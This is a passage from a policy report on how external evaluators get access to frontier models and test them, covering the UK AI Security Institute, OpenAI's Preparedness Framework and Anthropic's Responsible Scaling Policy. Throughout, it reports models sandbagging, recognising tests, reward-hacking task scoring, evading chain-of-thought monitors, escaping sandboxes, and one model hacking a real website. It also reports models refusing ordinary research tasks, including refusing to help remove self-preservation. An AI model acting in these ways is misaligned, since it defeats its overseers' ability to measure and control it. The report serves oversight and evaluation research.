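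The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. The researchers did find many open refusals from Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot. These models sometimes objected that self-preservation or whistleblowing could be legitimate and that they shouldn't help remove it, or that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without human oversight. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format some text for the study itself, on the grounds that the research involved deception.

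Testing a helpful-only version would have hidden this behaviour, since that version's training is meant to remove refusals. It would also have made the sabotage result harder to interpret. Honest work might reflect only the model's training to do whatever it is told, and dishonest work might be a side effect of that training, absent from the released model.

Testing a helpful-only version could show how capable a model is of sabotage when ordered to try, but the study was about tendencies. Capability is still worth knowing, because a model that can't get a flaw past its reviewers is less of a threat whatever its inclinations.

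Using models that refuse tasks also limited the results, because a run in which the model refuses gives little evidence of whether it would have sabotaged the task if it had accepted. A more serious limitation, which Souly and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model might commit sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught.

A model might also behave well because the scenario looks like a test. The Opus 4.5 snapshot's output mentioned that possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, against 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers put ordinary coding tasks through their simulation, even the best model could distinguish the results from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much better with the sabotage scenarios, often because the subject matter was so sensitive, and testing a different version would not fix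 that problem.

The study also offers a little evidence on whether a similar but earlier model can stand in for the final one, a question raised in the first section. The researchers used the released Opus 4.5 for one comparison because the snapshot was unavailable. The two had given very similar results on other measures of how well a model recognises a test when asked, but that doesn't show that they would be equally honest.

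Independent tests of a model's tendencies can also find behaviour that the developer's own tests did not. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra had found no case of the model exceeding its authorised scope. In September 2026 the institute announced that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right because the tests differed, but OpenAI's result alone would have given readers too favourable a view of the model.

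### Testing the safeguards themselves

The institute tests developers' safeguards separately from their models' abilities. For example, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability on simulated networks, where the model completed a 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. The institute also evaluated OpenAI's safeguards against malicious cyber use in a separate exercise.

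AISI says it had "in-depth model access", including "non-public tooling and safeguard details", for its 2025 work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, though "in-depth" doesn't identify which model versions it received. Testers who know how a defence works can attack it harder than most criminals could, so access to safeguard details makes for a tougher test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint attacks on the company's defences against biological misuse, followed by quick repairs.

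### The interruption of September 2026

Narayan was one of three ministers who gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). According to eWEEK's account, he defended the voluntary system and said that the institute already received recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But he accepted that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. The account does not list xAI or Meta among the companies providing early access, and it does not mention any model versions.

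The same week, Oxford researchers warned MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). They were soon proved right when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute and said that no organisation outside the US had access (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Mythos has looser safeguards than Fable, so it would have been more useful for testing capabilities.

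Later that month, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the cut-off was not total. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. He seemed to doubt that the access was secure, saying that when you rely on another country's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

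### What a British statute would have to specify

The government hasn't proposed compulsory testing. Narayan said in August that he would look at regulation if it became a better way to protect the public, and warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. The changes to a cybersecurity bill that he announced in October deal with reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. Alex Sobel, a backbench MP, has introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has no government backing and is unlikely to progress, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

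Under a voluntary system, companies may share more with testers they trust than their lawyers would concede under a statute, and a legal minimum can easily become the most that any company offers. But a voluntary system covers only companies that agree to take part, and Parliament can't easily check what it delivers. In September, the committee that heard from Narayan complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

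If Parliament did legislate, a useful statute would require developers to give evaluators at least two versions of a model: the one intended for release and a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests. It should also require developers to make the helpful-only version if none exists, which the EU's Code of Practice doesn't do. This seems a modest demand, since Anthropic already makes such versions for its own tests. The statute would also need a separate clause on fine-tuning, or developers could argue, as they can under the Code, that it was left out deliberately.

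The statute would also have to define what is tested, which eWEEK notes could be the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The July incidents suggest testing both, since a model without internet access couldn't have approached the maintainer of a real project. Consumer products raise a similar issue. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that in May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that the institute's work had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Only a test of the release version could show whether Grok's safeguards would block such images.

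The institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe. A law could still require developers to submit their models without giving the institute a veto over their release.

The hardest problem for a British testing law is that, however it was drafted, it could not make an American company defy an order from the US government. Britain could fine a company that sold an untested model to British customers. But if the US government again wanted a model kept from foreign testers, the company could obey both governments only by delaying its British launch. Parliament would have to decide whether to accept that delay.

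## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its private evaluators

Private evaluators such as METR test OpenAI's unreleased models under contracts with the company. Unlike the European Commission, they can't fine OpenAI, so the versions they receive depend on its policies and on what they can negotiate. The main policy is the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI measures whether a model could contribute to severe harm and decides what safeguards the model needs. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

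### Which framework applies

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, in December 2023. It made the company's Preparedness team responsible for coordinating third-party auditing. OpenAI also planned to test model versions that had no safeguards and that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April. It tracks models' biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing risks, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. The framework no longer covers persuasion, so a model's ability to manipulate voters can't trigger outside testing under it.

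Version 2 still seems to be in force in December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the safety report OpenAI published with those models in November, which rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and OpenAI still linked the framework's name to the April 2025 announcement. The company had strengthened its safeguards and paused some training in the meantime. But because it had only stated an expectation about when it would revise the framework, outsiders relying on the framework had no commitment to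 enforce.

### The version OpenAI tests itself

OpenAI intends its own capability tests to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model. The tests should use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on those tests. OpenAI accepts that this may require a separate model variant.

OpenAI's standard is a good one because it addresses refusals directly, whichever safeguard causes them. The version with the fewest safeguards, which the EU Code calls for, could still refuse many requests. In the formula from the first section, OpenAI's wording requires *r* to be close to zero. The version doesn't have to be helpful-only, since a model that refuses to write a threatening letter would still qualify if it answered nearly every question in the biology tests.

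Version 2 is weaker than the beta on fine-tuning. It says OpenAI should match its tests to the access attackers will have, and gives fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" as an example. OpenAI could therefore decide that it doesn't need to fine-tune a closed model for testing. This reasoning is fair as long as nobody steals the weights and customers can't fine-tune the model. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune it, the framework treats that as a change that may call for a new assessment.

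OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra come from tests in more than one configuration. The company reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on known browser flaws that CAISI also uses. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. It ran both tests with the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, not with the product's default settings. To find out whether models would cheat on very hard tasks, OpenAI put the safeguards in "observation-only mode", presumably so that they could record bad behaviour without blocking it. Neither configuration, as described, is a helpful-only model, but refusals can't have affected the ExploitBench result much, since Astra scored 100%.

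### When outsiders come in and who decides

The framework's standard for refusals applies to OpenAI's own tests. The passages on outside evaluators don't mention any version of the model, and outsiders come into the process fairly late:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, settles any doubt about whether a model is covered.
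2. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the group.
3. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or recommend a "deep dive", meaning further research that may include outside evaluations.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

OpenAI will work with third parties on capability tests if it judges that "a deployment warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". It will work with them on safeguard tests if it thinks the deployment warrants them and "high quality third-party testing is available". It may seek safeguard tests particularly for models above the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

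OpenAI decides whether outside testing is needed, whether a tester is good enough and whether the test is feasible. For instance, a launch date set by OpenAI itself might make a three-week evaluation "infeasible".

The order of the steps is a more serious problem. Outside testing is most valuable when the company's own tests have missed something, but a reassuring internal result is also the most likely reason for OpenAI to decide against it. Testing the low-refusal version makes such a miss less likely, but it doesn't help if the internal tests measure the wrong things or the model deliberately does badly on them. OpenAI has brought in outside evaluators much more often than the framework's wording would require.

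### The legally enforceable document promises less

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators. It serves as the company's framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators. It doesn't mention which model version evaluators would receive or whether they would get fine-tuning access.

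As the first section explained, SB 53 lets California's Attorney General sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The document OpenAI has designated as its framework says "may", and a company can't easily break a promise that it may do something. The Attorney General might argue that the Preparedness Framework counts too, because OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices. That argument would be hard to win, and winning it would only make the conditional wording above enforceable.

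OpenAI has signed the Code, so in the EU it must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, whatever its summary says, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. Someone who read only OpenAI's document could easily think outside evaluation was optional in the EU too.

### The release version by default

OpenAI's policy statement *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) does specify which versions outside assessors get. By default, they get models "intended to be public or production-ready". OpenAI provides deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, under strict security "when the evaluations necessitate it".

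| Document | OpenAI's own tests | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Beta framework, December 2023 | Include versions fine-tuned for misuse, without safeguards | Third-party auditing |
| Version 2, April 2025 | Use a version that almost never refuses; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | Evaluation if OpenAI finds it warranted, available and feasible |
| Testing policy, November 2025 | Not the subject | Public or production-ready version by default; helpful-only version where the test needs it |
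| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "State-of-the-art" tests; no version specified | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

The November policy's necessity test resembles the EU Code's, and a capability evaluation should meet it easily. But under the policy OpenAI presumably decides what is necessary, and an evaluator has nowhere to appeal. The policy doesn't offer fine-tuning.

Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with evaluators, included in the same statement, show that the version an evaluator receives also affects what it can publish. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications. One excerpt treats the outputs of any "non-public model" as confidential, and the term includes versions and snapshots that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the evaluator wants to publish. Because OpenAI never releases its helpful-only versions, an evaluator needs written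 permission to publish findings from one, even after the product has launched.

Another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without that permission if their results come from the public version, and expressly excludes results from any other version. It also ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. So evaluators have the least freedom to write about the version that best reveals a model's dangerous abilities.

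Some review is reasonable, since a careless report on a helpful-only model could reveal how to make a weapon. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, and it points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. (Apollo studies deception in AI models, and Irregular tests their hacking abilities.) But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so a contract on these terms would let it block an accurate finding it disliked. A clause restricting the review to dangerous details, trade secrets and factual errors would address the legitimate concerns.

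OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. A single paid evaluation probably doesn't make a firm financially dependent on OpenAI in the Code's sense, but a firm that earned most of its income from OpenAI might have trouble qualifying as independent.

### What private evaluators have received

Outsiders had tested versions with fewer safeguards before OpenAI published its testing policy in November 2025. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 external testers had snapshots "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity" for several months before GPT-4o launched in 2024. It also told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that assessors received early versions of o3 in 2025.

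The record is more detailed for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints and some of its own test results, and agreed not to retain evaluators' data where they needed this. Organisations testing for cyber and biological risks had access to the model both with and without safety mitigations. Several others could read its raw chain of thought.

For both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also asked a panel of biologists and other specialists to try their own biological misuse scenarios on a helpful-only model. The panel scored how much the model could help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

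| Evaluator and model | Version, by OpenAI's account | Access to reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist panel, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Helpful-only | Not stated |
| SecureBio (biology) and Irregular (cyber), GPT-5 | Probably with and without mitigations | Not stated |
| METR, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | Early checkpoint for GPT-5; not stated for GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 | Not stated | Yes |
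| Irregular, models tested in July 2026 | Reduced safeguards | Not stated |

The entry for SecureBio and Irregular is an inference. OpenAI lists SecureBio's virology test and Irregular's report among the work on GPT-5, and says that organisations in those two fields had both versions, but doesn't say which ones.

There is firmer evidence that outside evaluators can read models' reasoning text. METR and Apollo have had this access since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It matters when evaluators test for deliberate failure, as Apollo did with GPT-5.5. Apollo told the model, in effect, that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its launch. GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two sets and scored 99.6% on a related task.

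In 52% of the samples where the model had an incentive to do badly, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. Recognising that its honesty is being tested gives a model a good reason to be honest, so its answers, though reassuring on their own, are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's "time horizon" also changed on closer inspection. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Access to a helpful-only model wouldn't have fixed this problem, because it addresses refusals, which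 make a model look less capable than it is, and here cheating had inflated the estimate.

OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report which safeguards were on during a test and how many samples were unusable because the model refused. A reader could use those two facts to do the arithmetic from the first section. OpenAI's summaries of the METR and Apollo results in the same document don't include them.

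Testing time is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model, lists Apollo among the outside evaluators of the model's alignment. MindStudio, a software vendor, writes that Apollo had roughly three days. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but if the figure is right, Apollo had far less than the 20 business days that the EU Code considers suitable for most tests. Three days is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design a new one if the evaluator finds something strange.

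### gpt-oss and who gets to fine-tune

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its main question was whether a malicious person could fine-tune them to reach the High threshold in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI did its own adversarial fine-tuning. It concluded that even the resulting version fell short of High, and went ahead with the release.

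OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it. Over several weeks, it showed them records of the model's test runs and details of the fine-tuning method. Their recommendations led OpenAI to change the final process. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, which is more openness than most outside reviewers get.

OpenAI argued for a review on the grounds that few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment and expertise to fine-tune on this scale. An underpowered attempt by an outsider could have produced a low score that was falsely reassuring. This argument is convincing for a small non-profit with a few weeks and a modest budget, and a careful review was probably the better use of its time.

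A reviewer can find mistakes in the method but can't easily find out what another method would have achieved. Suppose a model can answer 45% of a set of hazardous questions, the alarm threshold is 50%, and the company's fine-tuning raises the score to 49%. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the procedure, even though a team with better training data could have reached 61%, and the only way to discover that is to let the other team try. OpenAI could have run the training on its own servers with data the evaluators chose, which would have answered much of its objection about equipment.

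After the release, anyone with suitable hardware could fine-tune gpt-oss and remove its safeguards without OpenAI's permission. An outside team could then test OpenAI's estimate properly, but if the result was bad, OpenAI could no longer recall the copies people had downloaded.

This timing looks worse in light of version 2 of the framework, where OpenAI says that any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them, because techniques keep improving. OpenAI can retest a closed model after release and add safeguards, but the estimate made before an open-weight model's release is the last one that can affect the decision to release it. Independent fine-tuning would therefore be most useful before release.

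### After the incidents of July 2026

On 29 July 2026 Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) described it a week later, along with the one at the UK's AI Security Institute. Irregular had set OpenAI's models hacking puzzles in a simulated environment and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target in one puzzle had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. It also found and used login details for the site. Irregular paused the tests and found no effects beyond the site's own data.

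OpenAI responded that it wanted to preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation and promised to review how it handles outside testing, including how it assesses requests for "internet access or lowered safeguards". The review could still leave evaluators with worse model versions, because refusing a request for lowered safeguards is cheaper than helping a small firm build a secure test environment.

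Active safeguards might well have stopped the attack on the website, but they would probably also have stopped the model from attempting the puzzles, and Irregular would have learned little about its abilities. The network connection was the cause that Irregular could fix without spoiling the test. Properly isolated servers, perhaps OpenAI's own, would let evaluators keep testing the version without active safeguards.

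Later that month, OpenAI planned for government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra and receive security guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it intended "to involve external organizations" as its approach developed. That statement is vaguer than the November 2025 policy, which at least mentioned helpful-only models.

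Reading a model's reasoning may also be getting less useful. The GPT-6.2 safety report, as quoted by thezvi, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Apollo's discovery about GPT-5.5 depended on the model writing down its suspicions. If a later model had the same suspicions but didn't write them down, an evaluator would have to look for them in its internal activity. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the November 2025 policy mentions giving outsiders access to that activity.

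## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its private evaluators

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It gives outsiders a larger role than OpenAI's main safety policy does, mostly in reviewing and commenting on Anthropic's reports about its models. The policy doesn't entitle anyone outside the company to test a model, with or without safeguards. Private evaluators still test Claude models, and since October 2026 six of them have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as employees.

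### The promise to test without safeguards

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, with some numerical rules for its own tests, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) applied that requirement to the choice of model version. Attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so Anthropic would test versions without safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, that could hide the model's capabilities. It would also consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning.

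Under the 2024 revision, Anthropic would also seek outside experts' input on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards, but it didn't promise them the model version its own staff tested.

Around the same time, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first policy. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It may well have been right, but an outsider who saw only the scores would have had no reason to ask whether they were too low.

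Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it would increase transparency and accountability. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July and still seems to be in force in December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the promise to test without safety mechanisms. The company commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to reporting capability and alignment evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Anthropic hasn't defined "appropriate", a qualifier that the EU Code also uses but defines.

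Anthropic still makes helpful-only versions and publishes results from them, so the change hasn't obviously altered its testing. But the company could now stop doing so without breaking or amending its policy.

A high score on a capability test also has weaker consequences than before. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to upgrade its safeguards when a model reached certain thresholds. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. If a model crosses one of the thresholds, Anthropic has to discuss this in a public risk report and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

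These reports are where outsiders come in.

| RSP version | Change affecting outsiders |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic seeks outside experts' input on its assessments |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic introduces risk reports and external review of them |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Different reviewers may each take different sections of a report |

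The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from Anthropic's management, helps choose the company's directors. Its new powers are an improvement, because without them management could both pick the reviewers and decide whether it needed any.

### How external review works

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all models publicly available at the time and some that only staff use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and send it to the board and the Trust. When Anthropic seeks a full external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment publicly.

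They see nearly everything that Anthropic has removed from the public version. They assess whether the report has enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are fair. They must keep some details confidential, such as a model's architecture and size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. As written, these terms give them more freedom than OpenAI's published contract excerpts give its evaluators.

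A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's leaders assess whether a model is highly capable, and they, the board or the Trust can declare that the public version leaves out too much. In September 2026 Anthropic still rated Claude Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers, so the policy didn't require the outside reviews done so far unless the Trust asked for them.

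The second condition has a sensible purpose, since anyone can criticise a report with nothing withheld. But ordinary readers can't question the staff, as a reviewer can.

The review also comes late. A report's cut-off date can be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months later, so a model launched just after the cut-off could be on sale for nearly seven months before a risk report covered it. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at launch, but it doesn't have to get that analysis externally reviewed.

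### Whether reading a report can replace testing the model

METR has done more of these reviews than anyone else. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 report, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

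Review is useful because it covers evidence that prompting the model cannot produce. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that its internal monitoring had caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the model did this at the same rate in tests, an evaluator who collected 1,000 completions would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%). A reviewer with access to the monitoring results could read about every case that Anthropic had found.

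Review is also more reliable than testing when a model recognises tests, because the model can't easily distort evidence of how a company supervises its models and what they do during ordinary work. Evaluators, especially small teams, will probably learn more from a month with a document than from a few hurried days with a model.

However, a report contains only what the company looked for and found. As with gpt-oss, reviewers can't tell what score better elicitation would have produced. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

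The limits of reviewing a developer's written argument without testing the model are clearest when the conclusion is a close call. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers working on biological or chemical weapons. It also judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A reviewer can assess whether the argument for that conclusion is careful, but somebody has to run more tests on a version that doesn't refuse to find out whether it's correct.

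Testing also reveals behavior that nobody planned to look for and that reviewers could not find in a report written beforehand. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Review can't replace testing for dangerous capabilities. For the risk that a model misbehaves inside the company, a well-informed review may be better than testing, though METR's practice suggests that reviewers want both. METR's impressions of the models in the 2025 pilot drew partly on its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The RSP would be stronger if reviewers could ask for a test when they found an argument unconvincing. Anthropic currently expects only to "invest some time" in answering follow-up questions.

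### What private evaluators have received

The system cards show outsiders testing a wide range of versions, often very quickly.

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before its launch in May 2025. The snapshot schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card and said it had since fixed a problem that affected the snapshot.

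Four months later, outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the EU Code's 20 business days. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

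The clearest statement about versions is in the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to the card, external evaluators test different iterations of the model, "for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both", and their findings contribute to launch decisions. This confirms that some outsiders get a version without harmlessness training. But the sentence doesn't specify which evaluators get which versions, and some may have received only a version with harmlessness training.

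Anthropic says it does this testing under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that covers its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. An evaluator therefore wouldn't find a legally enforceable promise of this testing in the RSP. The sentence in the card describes a practice, and to rely on that practice an evaluator would need similar wording in the compliance framework, or a contract.

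In November METR tested an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this version was better at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. The difference made METR's capability test more cautious, whereas the usual worry is that testing an early version will understate what the final model can do.

| Evaluator and model | Version | Time or stated limit |
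|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4 | Early snapshot | Anthropic fixed a known problem afterwards |
| Outside evaluators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release access | Less than a week |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | Two early checkpoints | About 12 days from first access to launch; no formal assessment |
| External evaluators, Claude Mythos 5.1 | With harmlessness training, without it, or both | Card gives no general rule on who gets which |
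| METR, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Early version | Stronger at AI research than the release |

### Why several snapshots can be better than a helpful-only version

A helpful-only version's behaviour may not carry over to the product (see the first section). Evaluators who test for misaligned behaviour learn more from several snapshots of the main training run, which show how a tendency develops.

Opus 4 shows why an evaluator may need more than one version of a model. An evaluator with only the early snapshot could not have checked whether Anthropic's fix worked, while one with only the final model might never have learned that there had been a problem or known where to look for traces of it.

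Tendencies can change quickly between versions. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These are separate releases over five months, not snapshots of one model, but the results show that an evaluator can't assume nearby versions behave alike.

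Snapshots also help to explain a falling rate of bad behaviour, which may mean that the model has become better behaved or that it has become better at noticing tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training, so the second explanation is plausible.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs 100 scenarios on each of two model snapshots. The model sabotages the task in 8 runs on the early snapshot and 2 on the late one. The number of runs without sabotage in which its output mentions a suspected test rises from 5 to 60.

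| Snapshot | Sabotage, all runs | Runs without voiced suspicion | Sabotage in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 of 100 (8%) | 95 | 8 of 95 (8.4%) |
| Late | 2 of 100 (2%) | 40 | 2 of 40 (5%) |

Across all runs, sabotage has fallen by three-quarters. Among the runs where the model voiced no suspicion, it has fallen by only about two-fifths, and with numbers this small even that could be chance. An evaluator given only the late snapshot would have seen the reassuring 2% and had nothing to compare it with. (The method isn't perfect, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.)

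Early snapshots also let evaluators build and debug their scenarios before the final model is ready, as the British government's researchers did for their sabotage study of Claude. When the final version arrives a week before launch, evaluators may not get any usable results without that preparation.

### What Anthropic promised after the 2026 incidents

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and promised to embed outside evaluators in the company as a first step. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that he said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

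Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate models, test safeguards and assess alignment. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe models during training, which could give them the series of snapshots that an alignment evaluator needs. But Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see.

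Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic to survive, but a team whose budget comes from the partnership has an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy.

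Negotiations over publication were harder than Amodei's promise suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions.

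Ten days later Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that largely supports that reply. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

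METR has the highest of three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
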